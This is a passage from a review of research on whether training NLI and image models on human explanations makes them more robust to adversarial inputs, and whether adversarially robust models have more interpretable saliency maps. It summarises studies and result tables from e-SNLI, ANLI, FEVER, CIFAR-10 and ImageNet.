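Developers' guesses about a model's weaknesses tend to change when someone tests them. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes training a small model for images and text, starting with 13 suspected weaknesses drawn partly from the model's failed outputs. A second model probed for these weaknesses, then rewrote all 13 descriptions and raised two to the highest severity. It effectively dropped one, geometry and multi-step math, without targeted probes, so this guess remains untested.

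Dynabench's error explanations could have served as starting guesses about why the model fails. Replacing "laid waste to" with "killed" tests the annotator's guess on a single example. Testing fifty such pairs with other violent idioms would show whether the model has a general weakness with them.

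## Does training on explanations make models more robust?

The usual argument for training on explanations is that a label often fits a spurious correlation as well as it fits the real reason, so a model can learn either one. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that "sleeping" predicts "contradiction" more strongly than any other word in SNLI's training data. A model can therefore label the pair about the man inspecting a uniform correctly from that one word. But a good explanation has to mention what the man is doing, so the model can't produce one from that word alone. Training on explanations should push the model to use the premise, which should make it harder to fool.

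The last step is the weakest, because a model can predict the label from the word "sleeping" and still write a sensible explanation. Researchers have tried several ways to link the label to the explanation.

### Choosing the evidence first

The strictest approach is to show only the explanation to the part of the system that answers. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen and colleagues tested two-stage models that work this way. A selector picks part of the input as a highlight, and a predictor answers from the highlight alone. If the selector leaves out a misleading sentence, that sentence can't fool the predictor.

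The attack adds a sentence that resembles the input but doesn't change the right answer. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", it adds "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. The resemblance matters, because adding random words or an unrelated Wikipedia sentence lowered the models' scores by only a point or two.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Highlight model | Highlight model trained on given highlights |
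|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | not tested |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | not tested |

Each cell gives the score before and after the attack (accuracy, or F1 for SQuAD). The highlight model in the middle column lost fewer points than BERT on four of the five datasets, but comparing drops overstates its advantage. On SQuAD it lost 20.6 points and BERT lost 28.1, but it started ten points lower and still scored lower after the attack. Under attack, it scored clearly higher than BERT on FEVER and the beer reviews, about the same on MultiRC, and lower on the other two. A second highlight method was clearly better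 than BERT only on the beer reviews.

The hotel result shows how the selector can fail. The task was to judge cleanliness, and the attack added sentences such as "My car is dirty." The selector included the adjective 98.5% of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", but only half the time when it was "old" or "new". It had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

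For the last column, Chen and colleagues also trained the selector to reproduce given highlights. People had marked these for FEVER and MultiRC, while for SQuAD they were the sentences containing the answers. The drops became 3 to 9 points larger because the extra training improved scores on ordinary inputs by 2 to 9 points but hardly changed scores under attack.

The attack capture rate, the share of the inserted text that ends up in the highlight, helps explain this. On MultiRC, training on human highlights raised the selector's overlap with those highlights (measured by F1) from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. On FEVER, with the attack at the start of the passage, the selector trained on human highlights picked the attack sentence 88% of the time, compared with 56% for the other selector. The system was 92.4% accurate when it found the right evidence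 and avoided the attack, but it did both in only 11% of cases. Training on human highlights probably makes the selector more likely to pick the attack sentence because that sentence and the ones people highlight both tend to resemble the claim.

On FEVER, training the model to ignore irrelevant text improved robustness more than training it on human highlights. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to reject them. This raised accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0% for the model without human highlights, and from 81.4% to 86.1% for the model with them. The inserted sentences also take much less work to produce than highlights, because a program can generate any number of them.

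### Steering attention

A gentler approach keeps the whole input but trains the model to give more weight to the words that people used in their explanations. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) did this with e-SNLI in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. In a model such as BERT, attention weights determine how much each word contributes when the model combines information from across the input.

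In one pair, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed." The explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Leaving out very common words, it shares "dog", "swims" and "sleeping" with the pair. "Dog" occurs in both texts, so there are four matching words, and each gets a target weight dᵢ of 1/4. All other words get a target of 0. Training then minimizes

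total loss = label loss + λ × average over heads of Σᵢ (aᵢ − dᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the model's actual weight for word i, a head is one of several sets of attention weights that BERT computes in parallel, and λ controls how much the explanations count. The model needs no explanations once training is over.

Averaged over 25 training runs, BERT's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on SNLI and from 79.4% to 80.2% on SNLI-hard, the part of the test set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. On HANS, which tests for word-overlap shortcuts, it rose from 56.8% to 58.4%, but this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. BERT did worse with shuffled target weights than with no targets, so the information in the explanations helped.

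The gains are real but small, and they did not extend to ANLI, where accuracy went from 31.8% to 31.4%, both slightly below chance. Better attention was evidently not enough to make a BERT model trained on SNLI competent at ANLI.

Stacey and colleagues also retested an adapted version of LIREx, an earlier method that generates an explanation for each possible label. The adapted version raised accuracy by 1.0 point on SNLI but lowered it by 0.9 points on MNLI, so explanations can help a model on familiar data while making it slightly worse on other data.

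### Writing an explanation with the answer

The written explanations that Dynabench collected could instead be used to train a model to write an explanation as well as a label. Ross and colleagues trained six models this way, with 140 to 774 million parameters, from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 NLI examples, with explanations from e-SNLI. Each model wrote its label first and the explanation second. The tests included HANS, pairs that people had edited to change the label, and SNLI items whose cue words point to the wrong label.

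Training on explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when there was little data, but with more data it made every model except BART-large worse on at least some tests. It made the T5 models worse on HANS regardless of the amount of data, though the larger one improved on another measure. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less.

Even the gains were modest. BART-large, trained on 1,000 examples without explanations, had an accuracy of 73.8% on the items with misleading cue words. Adding explanations raised this baseline by 2.0 points (standard error 0.9), while adding shuffled explanations, which belonged to other examples, lowered it by 2.5 points (standard error 1.6). HANS was uninformative for this comparison because the model scored near chance on it regardless of training.

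The content of the explanations also mattered in a second task, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One question was where you would get a dog if you did not have one. The right answer, "pet store", was explained by what pet stores sell, and wrong options were explained by facts such as that a neighbor's dog belongs to the neighbor. Training BART-large on 1,000 explanations of right answers raised its accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of wrong options lowered it by 4.1 points. Combining the two lowered it by 2.3 points. The explanations of wrong options were about twice as long, but accuracy still fell when they were cut to a similar maximum length.

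Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) got a much more favorable result in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They planted a cue in the training data by choosing which examples to include. For example, every pair labeled "entailment" might be longer than the median and every other pair shorter, so length alone predicted all 1,000 training labels. In the test set, the cue did not predict the label. The model, the largest version of GPT-3, wrote its explanation before its answer.

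On e-SNLI, simplified here to deciding whether one sentence entails another, the model trained on labels alone was 91.6% accurate without a planted cue and averaged 71.4% across four planted cues. Training with explanations lowered the first figure to 89.2% but raised the second to 84.4%. The benefit was also large on CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims, but it was smaller for detecting offensive posts and absent for choosing the more sensible of two sentences.

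Ludan and colleagues also tested shuffled explanations, which they exchanged only among examples with the same label. These are the average accuracies over three of the planted cues:

| Training data | e-SNLI | CREAK |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.4% | 68.1% |
| Labels and shuffled explanations | 76.6% | 72.6% |
| Labels and matching explanations | 84.3% | 79.7% |

Shuffled explanations provided about a quarter of the benefit, so most of it came from the explanations' content. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote, starting from ten human examples, also helped. Their gain over labels alone was 10.1 points on e-SNLI, compared with 13.1 for human explanations, and 8.3 points on CREAK, compared with 10.0.

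### Why the results differ

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ludan and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, and with that little data Ross and colleagues also saw gains for most of their models. The cues also differed in strength. Those planted by Ludan and colleagues predicted every training label, whereas a model that sees only the hypothesis gets about 72% of SNLI right. When Ludan and colleagues weakened one of their e-SNLI cues, explanations helped only when its correlation with the label was above roughly 0.8. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also reports better results from training with given reasons when the training data contains strong spurious correlations.

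Model size also matters. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 points over all planted cues and datasets for the largest GPT-3 model, but by only 1.8 for the smallest. Without a planted cue, they lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 13.2 points, perhaps because it had trouble writing good explanations. That model had 2.7 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the largest in the study by Ross and colleagues.

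The order of the output may be another reason. A model that writes its explanation first can use that text when it chooses the label. If the label comes first, the explanation can affect it only through what the model learned in training. The two studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much the order contributes.

A large amount of training data does not always make explanations harmful. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) also put the label first, but they used larger models and a third of the training data from e-SNLI and ANLI, more than twice the largest amount Ross and colleagues tried. With explanations, T5-3B, which has three billion parameters, improved from 74.9%, 58.9% and 57.9% on ANLI's three rounds to 81.8%, 72.5% and 74.8%. The 11-billion-parameter T0 gained between 5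 and 7 points per round.

These figures warrant caution. T5-3B's new average, 76.4%, would put a small model from 2019 almost level with the 77.9% that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported for Grok 4.7 in 2026. T5-3B had the advantage of training on ANLI, but so did T0, which gained far less from explanations. HANS tests whether models rely on shortcuts, so a model that had stopped using them should not get worse at it. Yet explanations lowered T5-3B's accuracy on HANS from 46.3% to 30.3% for one shortcut and from 38.6% to 17.1% for another, while T0 improved on both.

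Kavumba and colleagues argue that explanations stop models from learning superficial cues. When they trained T0 on hypotheses alone, it scored 63.7% on e-SNLI with labels only but 33.1%, which is chance, when it also had to write explanations. This would be strong evidence if the second model had otherwise trained normally, but a related control casts doubt on that. T0 scored 0% when the "explanations" were random words. Guessing would get a third of the answers right, so the random text must have disrupted the model's output altogether. Having to explain a label without the premise may also have disrupted it somewhat.

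### Explanations in the prompt

Current language models can learn from examples in a prompt without further training. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) prompted five models with eight labeled examples, with and without explanations. When testing on ANLI, they took the examples and human explanations from ANLI too, so this is one of the few direct tests of the reasons ANLI's writers gave. The table shows average accuracy over ANLI's three rounds.

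| Model | No explanations | ANLI writers' reasons | Explanations by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.8% | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 47.1% | 49.4% | 52.1% |
| Vicuna 30B | 50.0% | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.2% | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.1% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

The writers' reasons helped three models and hurt two, while explanations by GPT-3.5 helped all five, by 3.5 to 7.5 points. GPT-3.5 received the correct label and a few human explanations before writing each of these. Without the human examples, its explanations were longer, and four of the five models did worse on ANLI with them than with no explanations. Asking for shorter explanations recovered much of the loss across the full set of tests.

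Style seems to be part of the problem with human explanations. On a test of negation, Zephyr was given human explanations from e-SNLI and had to judge whether "None of them supported her" entails "One of them supported her". It wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." This is an e-SNLI template with the two texts pasted in, and it explains nothing. He and colleagues measured the overlap and found that models given human explanations often copied the premise and hypothesis in this way, imitating templates that had been only a nuisance in the dataset.

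The explanations also had to match their examples. When He and colleagues shuffled the explanations within the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations. In the fine-tuning experiment by Ludan and colleagues, shuffled explanations still helped slightly, but each one always fitted the label of its new example.

*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) extended this method to newer models. In this version, each example in the prompt has an explanation for every possible label, including the wrong ones. For the new item, the model likewise argues for entailment, neutral and contradiction, then chooses the label with the strongest argument. The results below are averaged over ANLI's three rounds.

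| Model | No explanations | Explanation of the correct label | Explanations of all three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 68.2% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.5% | 67.8% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 68.3% | 69.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63.9% | 65.4% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 51.6% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The order is the same for every model, although some of the differences are about as large as the variation between sets of examples. GPT-4o's answers suggest why the extra explanations help. Models that explain only one label often answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't state the hypothesis outright. In one item, GPT-4o had to use other details in the text to work out when an American football player's career ended. It answered "neutral" with one explanation but did the calculation with three.

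Arguing for every label can also lead a model to read too much into a text. GPT-4o sometimes relied on outside knowledge of a film or its director, which NLI does not allow. On SNLI itself, four of the five models did worse with this method than with at least one of the two alternatives, explaining only the correct label or giving no explanations. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, fell from 89.8% without explanations to 82.7% with this method. Honda and Oka treat this trade-off between familiar and adversarial data as an open problem.

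### Reasoning without examples

Honda and Oka also tested GPT-4o with a prompt that contained no explanations and only told it to think step by step. It averaged 68.8% on ANLI, slightly above the 68.2% it averaged when each example included an explanation of the correct label. For a model that can already reason, ordinary explanations of a label seem to add almost nothing beyond an instruction to think step by step.

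Telling GPT-4o to think about why each label could be correct did not help further. The average was 68.5%, and the model often gave a general step-by-step answer instead of following the instruction. It needed examples to follow the procedure. Sampling three separate lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer gave 69.0%, still below the 70.9% from explaining all three labels.

These results are for a 2024 model, and models have since become much better at reasoning before they answer. Grok 4.7, which does so by default, had the highest ANLI average of the models Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026, but it differs from the others in many ways besides its reasoning. ANLI is also a fixed test, written against models that did not reason. A good score shows that reasoning helps with examples written to fool those older models. An attacker could try to mislead a current model's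 reasoning, and testing for that requires new examples written against that model.

### Checking the answer against predicted reasons

Explanations can also be used to check a model's answers. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, did this for image classifiers. For each pair of classes, such as dogs and cats, they defined a concept as whatever the two have in common and the other classes lack. They then trained an extra layer of the network to detect these concepts. Ten classes give 45 concepts, nine of which apply to any one class. If the classifier answers "dog", the system checks whether it has also detected the concepts that apply to dogs and no others. If too many are wrong, the system marks the answer as unreliable.

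On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 91% of answers passed the check. Those answers were 93% accurate, compared with 48% for the rest. The check also caught at least 98% of the altered images from three standard attacks, but only 41% of those from a fourth. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it caught about half.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool the concept detector as well. On CIFAR-10, this took changes about 17 times as large on average as attacking only the class. People noticed the larger changes 85% of the time but did no better than guessing with the smaller ones. A simpler check, based on the classifier's confidence, was about as good at picking out accurate answers but much easier to attack.

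This robustness is limited because the check flags bad answers but doesn't correct them. It is also unclear whether the concepts count as reasons. The feature that dogs share with cats might be paws, the absence of stripes, or some unnamed mixture, and Nanda and colleagues accept that people may not recognize it. The protection may come mostly from redundancy, since an attacker has to change many outputs consistently instead of one. A model could gain that protection without becoming easier to understand.

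### What about explanations of errors?

None of these studies trained a model on separate error explanations, which were new in Dynabench's fourth round. The ANLI prompts used by He and colleagues come closest, because some of the writers' reasons include a guess about the model. Those guesses might be why the reasons made Llama 2 and Vicuna perform worse, or the reasons might have been poorly written. There is no way to tell which, because the guesses weren't recorded in a separate field.

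Error explanations would probably not work well as text for a model to imitate. A model can learn something about an idiom from the explanation that Mora García's assassination means someone "laid waste" to him, but an error explanation such as "The system did not recognize the phrase" leaves out what the phrase means. A model trained to write error explanations would learn to describe an older model's failures, which is a different skill from avoiding them.

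Information about wrong answers can still be useful in other forms. Chen and colleagues improved their selector by showing it sentences to reject, and Honda and Oka improved GPT-4o by having it argue for each label before choosing. In the Mora García example, the case for "neutral" is that the passage never says anyone laid waste to anything, and the case for "entailment" is that the phrase can mean killing. Seeing both arguments might help a model notice that the label depends on how it reads the idiom. But training BART-large on explanations of why the other options were wrong made it worse.

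A developer could also use the guess to choose new training examples. If tests confirm an annotator's suspicion that a model misinterprets violent idioms, the developer can add correctly labeled examples covering many such idioms. The model would not be trained on the error explanation itself, so any gain in robustness would come from the new examples.

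## Do robust models become easier to explain?

Training a model on explanations does not reliably make it robust, but a model made robust by other means might be easier to explain. Most tests of this idea use image classifiers, where anyone can compare an explanation with the picture.

### Training on the worst case

A change to an image that is too small to notice can make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. The best-known defense is adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, an algorithm searches for the small change δ that increases the model's error the most, and the model then learns from the changed image. With L for the error, θ for the model's parameters and ε for the largest change allowed, training looks for

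min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The search uses the input gradient, which here measures how sensitive the model's error or score is to each pixel. The gradient has one number per pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture, called a saliency map.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared these maps for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and pictures of animals. The ordinary networks' maps looked like noise, but the robust networks' maps followed edges and other features that people notice, even though the only processing was to scale and clip the values for display.

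They also followed the gradient to raise the model's error, changing images far more than the training had allowed. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original when the network was ordinary, but often looked like a picture of a different class when it was robust.

Tsipras and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory". A map that looks like the object is a plausible explanation, but it may not be more faithful or help anyone predict what the model will do.

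### The linear case

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) shows that robustness and a recognizable gradient are the same thing in a simple case. The classifier in this case multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If x is the list of pixel values and z is the list of weights, the total is x·z, and its gradient is z for every image.

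An attacker who adds a change e to the image alters the total by e·z. For a change of length ‖e‖, the largest possible effect is ‖e‖ × ‖z‖, which the attacker gets by pointing e along z or directly against it. The answer flips once this effect exceeds |x·z|, so the distance from the image to the decision boundary is

distance = |x·z| / ‖z‖

Etmann and colleagues measure the resemblance between the image and the gradient as

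alignment = |x·gradient| / ‖gradient‖

The gradient is z, so the two quantities are equal. For an image of a given length, both are largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image or of its negative.

This only works if the boundary passes through the point where every pixel is zero. Many classifiers also add a constant b, the bias, to the total. The distance then becomes |x·z + b| / ‖z‖, while the alignment stays the same. Here are four made-up classifiers and an image with just two pixels, 3 and 4:

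| Weights | Bias | Distance to the boundary | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 4, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, −3 | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The last classifier is as hard to fool on this image as the first, but its gradient does not align with the image at all. The distance can exceed the alignment by at most |b| / ‖z‖, which is 5 here.

"Distance" in this derivation means distance to any change of answer, including a change from a wrong answer to the right one.

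### What carries over to deep networks

Most image networks of that period used ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network has no biases, doubling every pixel doubles every score, and Etmann and colleagues prove that a version of the equality still holds. In this version, the distance is an estimate that treats the network as linear all the way to the boundary, and the gradient is taken of the difference between two classes' scores. The link is looser in practice because saliency maps usually show the gradient for one class and real networks have biases.

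To see how much of it remains, they trained 16 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs at seven strengths of robust training. They penalized large input gradients instead of using adversarial training. They then attacked 1,000 images per network.

On ImageNet, networks with a higher median distance also had a higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with distance at first and then leveled off. Within a single network, distance and alignment were highly correlated across MNIST images but showed no visible correlation across ImageNet images. A clear saliency map for a photograph therefore doesn't mean that the photograph is hard to attack.

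The ImageNet networks also seem to have become more linear as they became more robust. In one of Etmann and colleagues' bounds, the share due to alignment rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, and the rest came from the biases. This would explain why alignment rose faster than robustness on ImageNet.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. In MNIST, the background pixels are zero, so they add nothing to x·gradient. If a network recognizes a 3 partly because the strokes that would make it an 8 are missing, a good saliency map should mark the empty space, but this would lower the alignment. The score also depends on how the image is encoded, such as in which color space.

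### Why the maps might improve

One account is that robust networks use different features. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. 

In a numerical example, the label is either 1 or −1. One feature matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost pure noise, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

Averaging the 10,000 weak features gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, because the noise cancels out. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses all the leanings, and accuracy drops below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.06 can't turn 1 into −1. It is also easier to explain, because a single feature decides every answer.

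People might not recognize the strong feature in this example. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people will often recognize the features a robust network uses, because people also ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore those changes should rely on things that people see. This is a tendency at best, since a lookup table with random labels can be just as robust.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, instead point to the shape of the decision boundary. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into many regions and is linear within each one. The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the boundary that its own region would have if it went on forever, and the network may have no boundary there. If the gradient changes slowly from place to place, it is a better guide to the nearest real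 boundary. With n for the perpendicular to that boundary, x′ for the nearest point on it and λ for a limit on how fast the gradient changes, they prove that

‖n − gradient at x‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x′‖

We can't settle the question with this bound, because robust training also moves the boundary further away. The gradient becomes a better guide only if λ shrinks by more than the distance to the boundary grows.

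Wang and colleagues measured the gap between a network's gradient at an image and its gradient at the nearest successful attack they could find. On ImageNet, the gap was 8.48 for an ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robust ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 59.9 for an ordinary network to 1.23 for a robust one. Some of this drop may only mean that robust networks have smaller gradients. Two gradients scaled to length 1 can differ by at most 2, so a gap of 59.9 shows that the gradients were not scaled this way before they were compared.

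More tellingly, they also found that computing attributions from the nearby boundary, instead of from the image alone, made the maps sharper and more concentrated on the object, even for ordinary networks. Those networks had evidently already been using the object to some extent, but the usual method had failed to show it.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gives a third account, which also covers networks that are too robust. Realistic photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Some changes to a realistic image produce another realistic image, while others produce something no camera would. A network has off-manifold robustness if the unrealistic changes don't affect its output. If realistic changes still do, its gradient points toward them and so looks like part of a picture.

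The study compared gradients with separate estimates of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the two became more similar as robustness increased under three training methods. On small ImageNet images, networks that were too robust were less accurate, and their gradients matched the estimates less closely. A network that always gives the same answer is the extreme case, because its gradient is zero everywhere and its saliency map is blank.

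The question is still open, and new papers such as *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) continue to address it. For explainability, it matters most whether robust training changes the features a network relies on or only the quality of its gradients. If robust networks rely more on recognizable features, any good attribution method should show this, but if their gradients just indicate the decision boundary more accurately, only gradient-based methods should improve.

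### Nine attribution methods on twelve networks

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet network designs, along with two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mix of normal and attacked images. The study applied up to nine attribution methods to 2,000 images per network, using images that both versions of a design had labeled correctly.

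Three of the methods, including integrated gradients, use input gradients. Two, CAM and GradCAM, build a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. The other four, including LIME, hide or blur parts of the image and measure the effect on the output.

Two of the four measures use boxes that people drew around the main object. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside the box. The localization measure draws a second box around the high-scoring area and checks whether the two boxes overlap by more than half. The other two track the network's confidence. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and averages the confidence along the way, so a low score is good. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds those pixels first, so a high score is good.

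The robust networks did significantly better on both box measures with gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with the other methods. One would expect this if robust training mainly improves the gradients. The evidence is not conclusive, though, since a map as coarse as GradCAM's could hide a real difference in the features a network uses.

The table shows the scores for each design, averaged over eight methods, with the ordinary network first and the robust one second.

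| Design | Accuracy under attack | Pointing game | Localization | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.2% → 22.3% | 78.0 → 77.5 | 43.8 → 41.8 | 0.58 → 0.33 | 0.074 → 0.030 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.1% → 31.2% | 84.6 → 84.3 | 50.9 → 52.6 | 0.63 → 0.43 | 0.073 → 0.051 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.0% → 29.7% | 83.4 → 83.6 | 50.3 → 50.7 | 0.61 → 0.34 | 0.086 → 0.034 |
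| ResNet-50 | 0.4% → 36.1% | 80.1 → 84.6 | 46.1 → 53.3 | 0.73 → 0.50 | 0.108 → 0.057 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.5% → 41.8% | 80.4 → 84.8 | 45.7 → 52.1 | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.135 → 0.054 |

On the box measures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 gained 4 to 7 points, while the other three designs changed by about 2 points or less in either direction. The robust networks also had lower ordinary accuracy; ResNet-50, for example, fell from 76.2% to 56.3%.

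The ordinary network scores better on Insertion in every row and the robust one scores better on Deletion, probably because robust networks are less confident. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56. Suppose removing the top fifth of the pixels lowers each network's confidence linearly to zero. The ordinary network then gets a Deletion score of 0.089 and the robust one 0.056, although the two maps are equally good.

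Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average Deletion score. They advise against using either measure to compare networks that differ in confidence. Crothers and colleagues had found that a deletion-based score made a robust text classifier look worse, so the bias can go in either direction.

The box measures avoid this problem, but they are reliable only if the network uses the object. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and get a low score. They therefore measure plausibility, much like overlap with human highlights in text.

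In this study's test, the two networks trained on mixed images were the most robust but did not have the best maps, which is evidence against a simple correlation. Their accuracy under attack was 69.0% and 73.6%, about twice that of the robust ResNet-50, but their localization scores were 50.1 and 48.1, compared with 53.3 for the ResNet-50. A stronger attack than the seven-step one used here might change that order.

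### From clear gradients to robustness

Some researchers have tried the reverse, training networks to have interpretable gradients and then testing their robustness. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports some gain in robustness from this training.

Such a gain is hard to interpret, as a penalty proposed by Etmann and colleagues illustrates. With g for the gradient, training would try to reduce

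‖x‖² × ‖g‖² − (x·g)²

The penalty is zero when the gradient points in the same direction as the image, which is the intended effect. But it is also zero when the gradient itself is zero, so a network can reduce the penalty just by becoming less sensitive to its input. That alone would make it harder to attack. Etmann and colleagues warn against confusing these two effects. A fair test would include a second network trained only to have small gradients. If it became equally robust, the gradient's resemblance to the image would have added nothing to the first network's robustness.

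### Text has no picture to inspect

These findings are hard to apply to language models for two reasons. First, a pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word like "killed" can't be changed by a similarly small amount. An algorithm can slightly alter the numbers that represent the word, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. Second, the gradient for a word is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at it.

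The argument from human perception is also weaker for text. People don't notice tiny changes to pixels, so a good image classifier should ignore them. In text, adding "not" is a small change that often reverses the label, so someone has to decide which changes a model should ignore. A model trained to ignore swapped synonyms or names may still fail on the idioms and implied facts that ANLI's writers used. Prasad and colleagues found that NLI models with higher accuracy on ANLI generally did not match the writers' reasons any better.

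Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) report the most favorable result for text in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*. They trained BERT to classify a text and, at the same time, mark the words that people had highlighted as reasons for the classification. They used two kinds of adversarial training. One replaced names, places and numbers outside the human highlights, and the other slightly altered the vectors that represent the words.

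| Training | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: highlight F1 | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: highlight F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of adversarial training | 94.0% | 50.6 | 67.7% | 57.3 |
| Only altered numbers | 93.5% | 48.0 | 66.6% | 55.5 |
| Only replaced words | 93.6% | 48.1 | 63.6% | 55.5 |
| Neither | 93.1% | 47.7 | 63.9% | 54.7 |

Adversarial training raised the match with human highlights by about 3 points on both datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that robust models lead to better highlights. But part of the gain may come simply from more training data, since replacing words roughly doubled the number of training examples with highlights. Altering the numbers adds no such examples, but on the film reviews it gave a clear improvement only when combined with word replacement.

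The highlights also don't necessarily show how the model classifies. The part that marks words is trained to imitate human highlights, and it receives the predicted label as an input. It shares an encoder with the classifier, but the classifier doesn't have to use the marked words.

The robustness figures also need careful reading. Li and colleagues attacked 100 film reviews with three programs that replace or misspell words. They report that the success rate of one program, PWWS, fell from 96.7% against ordinary BERT to 26.9% against their model, which still got 38 reviews right under this attack. If the success rate is the share of correct answers that the attack overturned, their model must have had only 52 right beforehand, although its test accuracy was 94%. Accuracy under attack is the safer comparison. Between ordinary BERT and their model, it rose from 3% to 38% with PWWS, from 1%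 to 22% with TextFooler and from 9% to 38% with TextBugger.

The same test offers weak evidence of the reverse effect, that learning from explanations may make a model more robust. An earlier model by Pruthi and colleagues also learned from human highlights, but without this adversarial training. Its accuracy under TextBugger was 31%, compared with 9% for ordinary BERT, but under PWWS it was only 4%, compared with 3% for BERT. Any benefit from the highlights therefore depended on the attack.

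Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, propose estimating a model's robustness from the average size of its LIME weights, which can be computed without gradients. The method could in principle work for text, but they tested it on images. On CIFAR-10, as accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 66.6% across six networks, the average weight fell by 1.2%, from 0.6028 to 0.5956. On 100 ImageNet images, the difference was 0.04%.

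Robust models had smaller weights on all the datasets. Smaller weights mean that a model's output changes less when its input changes, which is close to the definition of robustness, but they don't make the model easier to explain. Vora and Samala also say that robust models have sharper explanations, but their evidence is a visual comparison of digits.

Cresswell (2025) is more pessimistic in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. According to this survey, adversarial training often gives image classifiers more interpretable features, but robust features in other kinds of data don't show the same match with patterns that people perceive. The two papers it cites for this are about attacks on reading comprehension and speech recognition systems, and are evidence that such systems are easy to fool. Showing that robust training fails to make their features recognizable would require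 comparing ordinary and robust versions, as Nourelahi and colleagues did for images.

### Computing reasons from attacks

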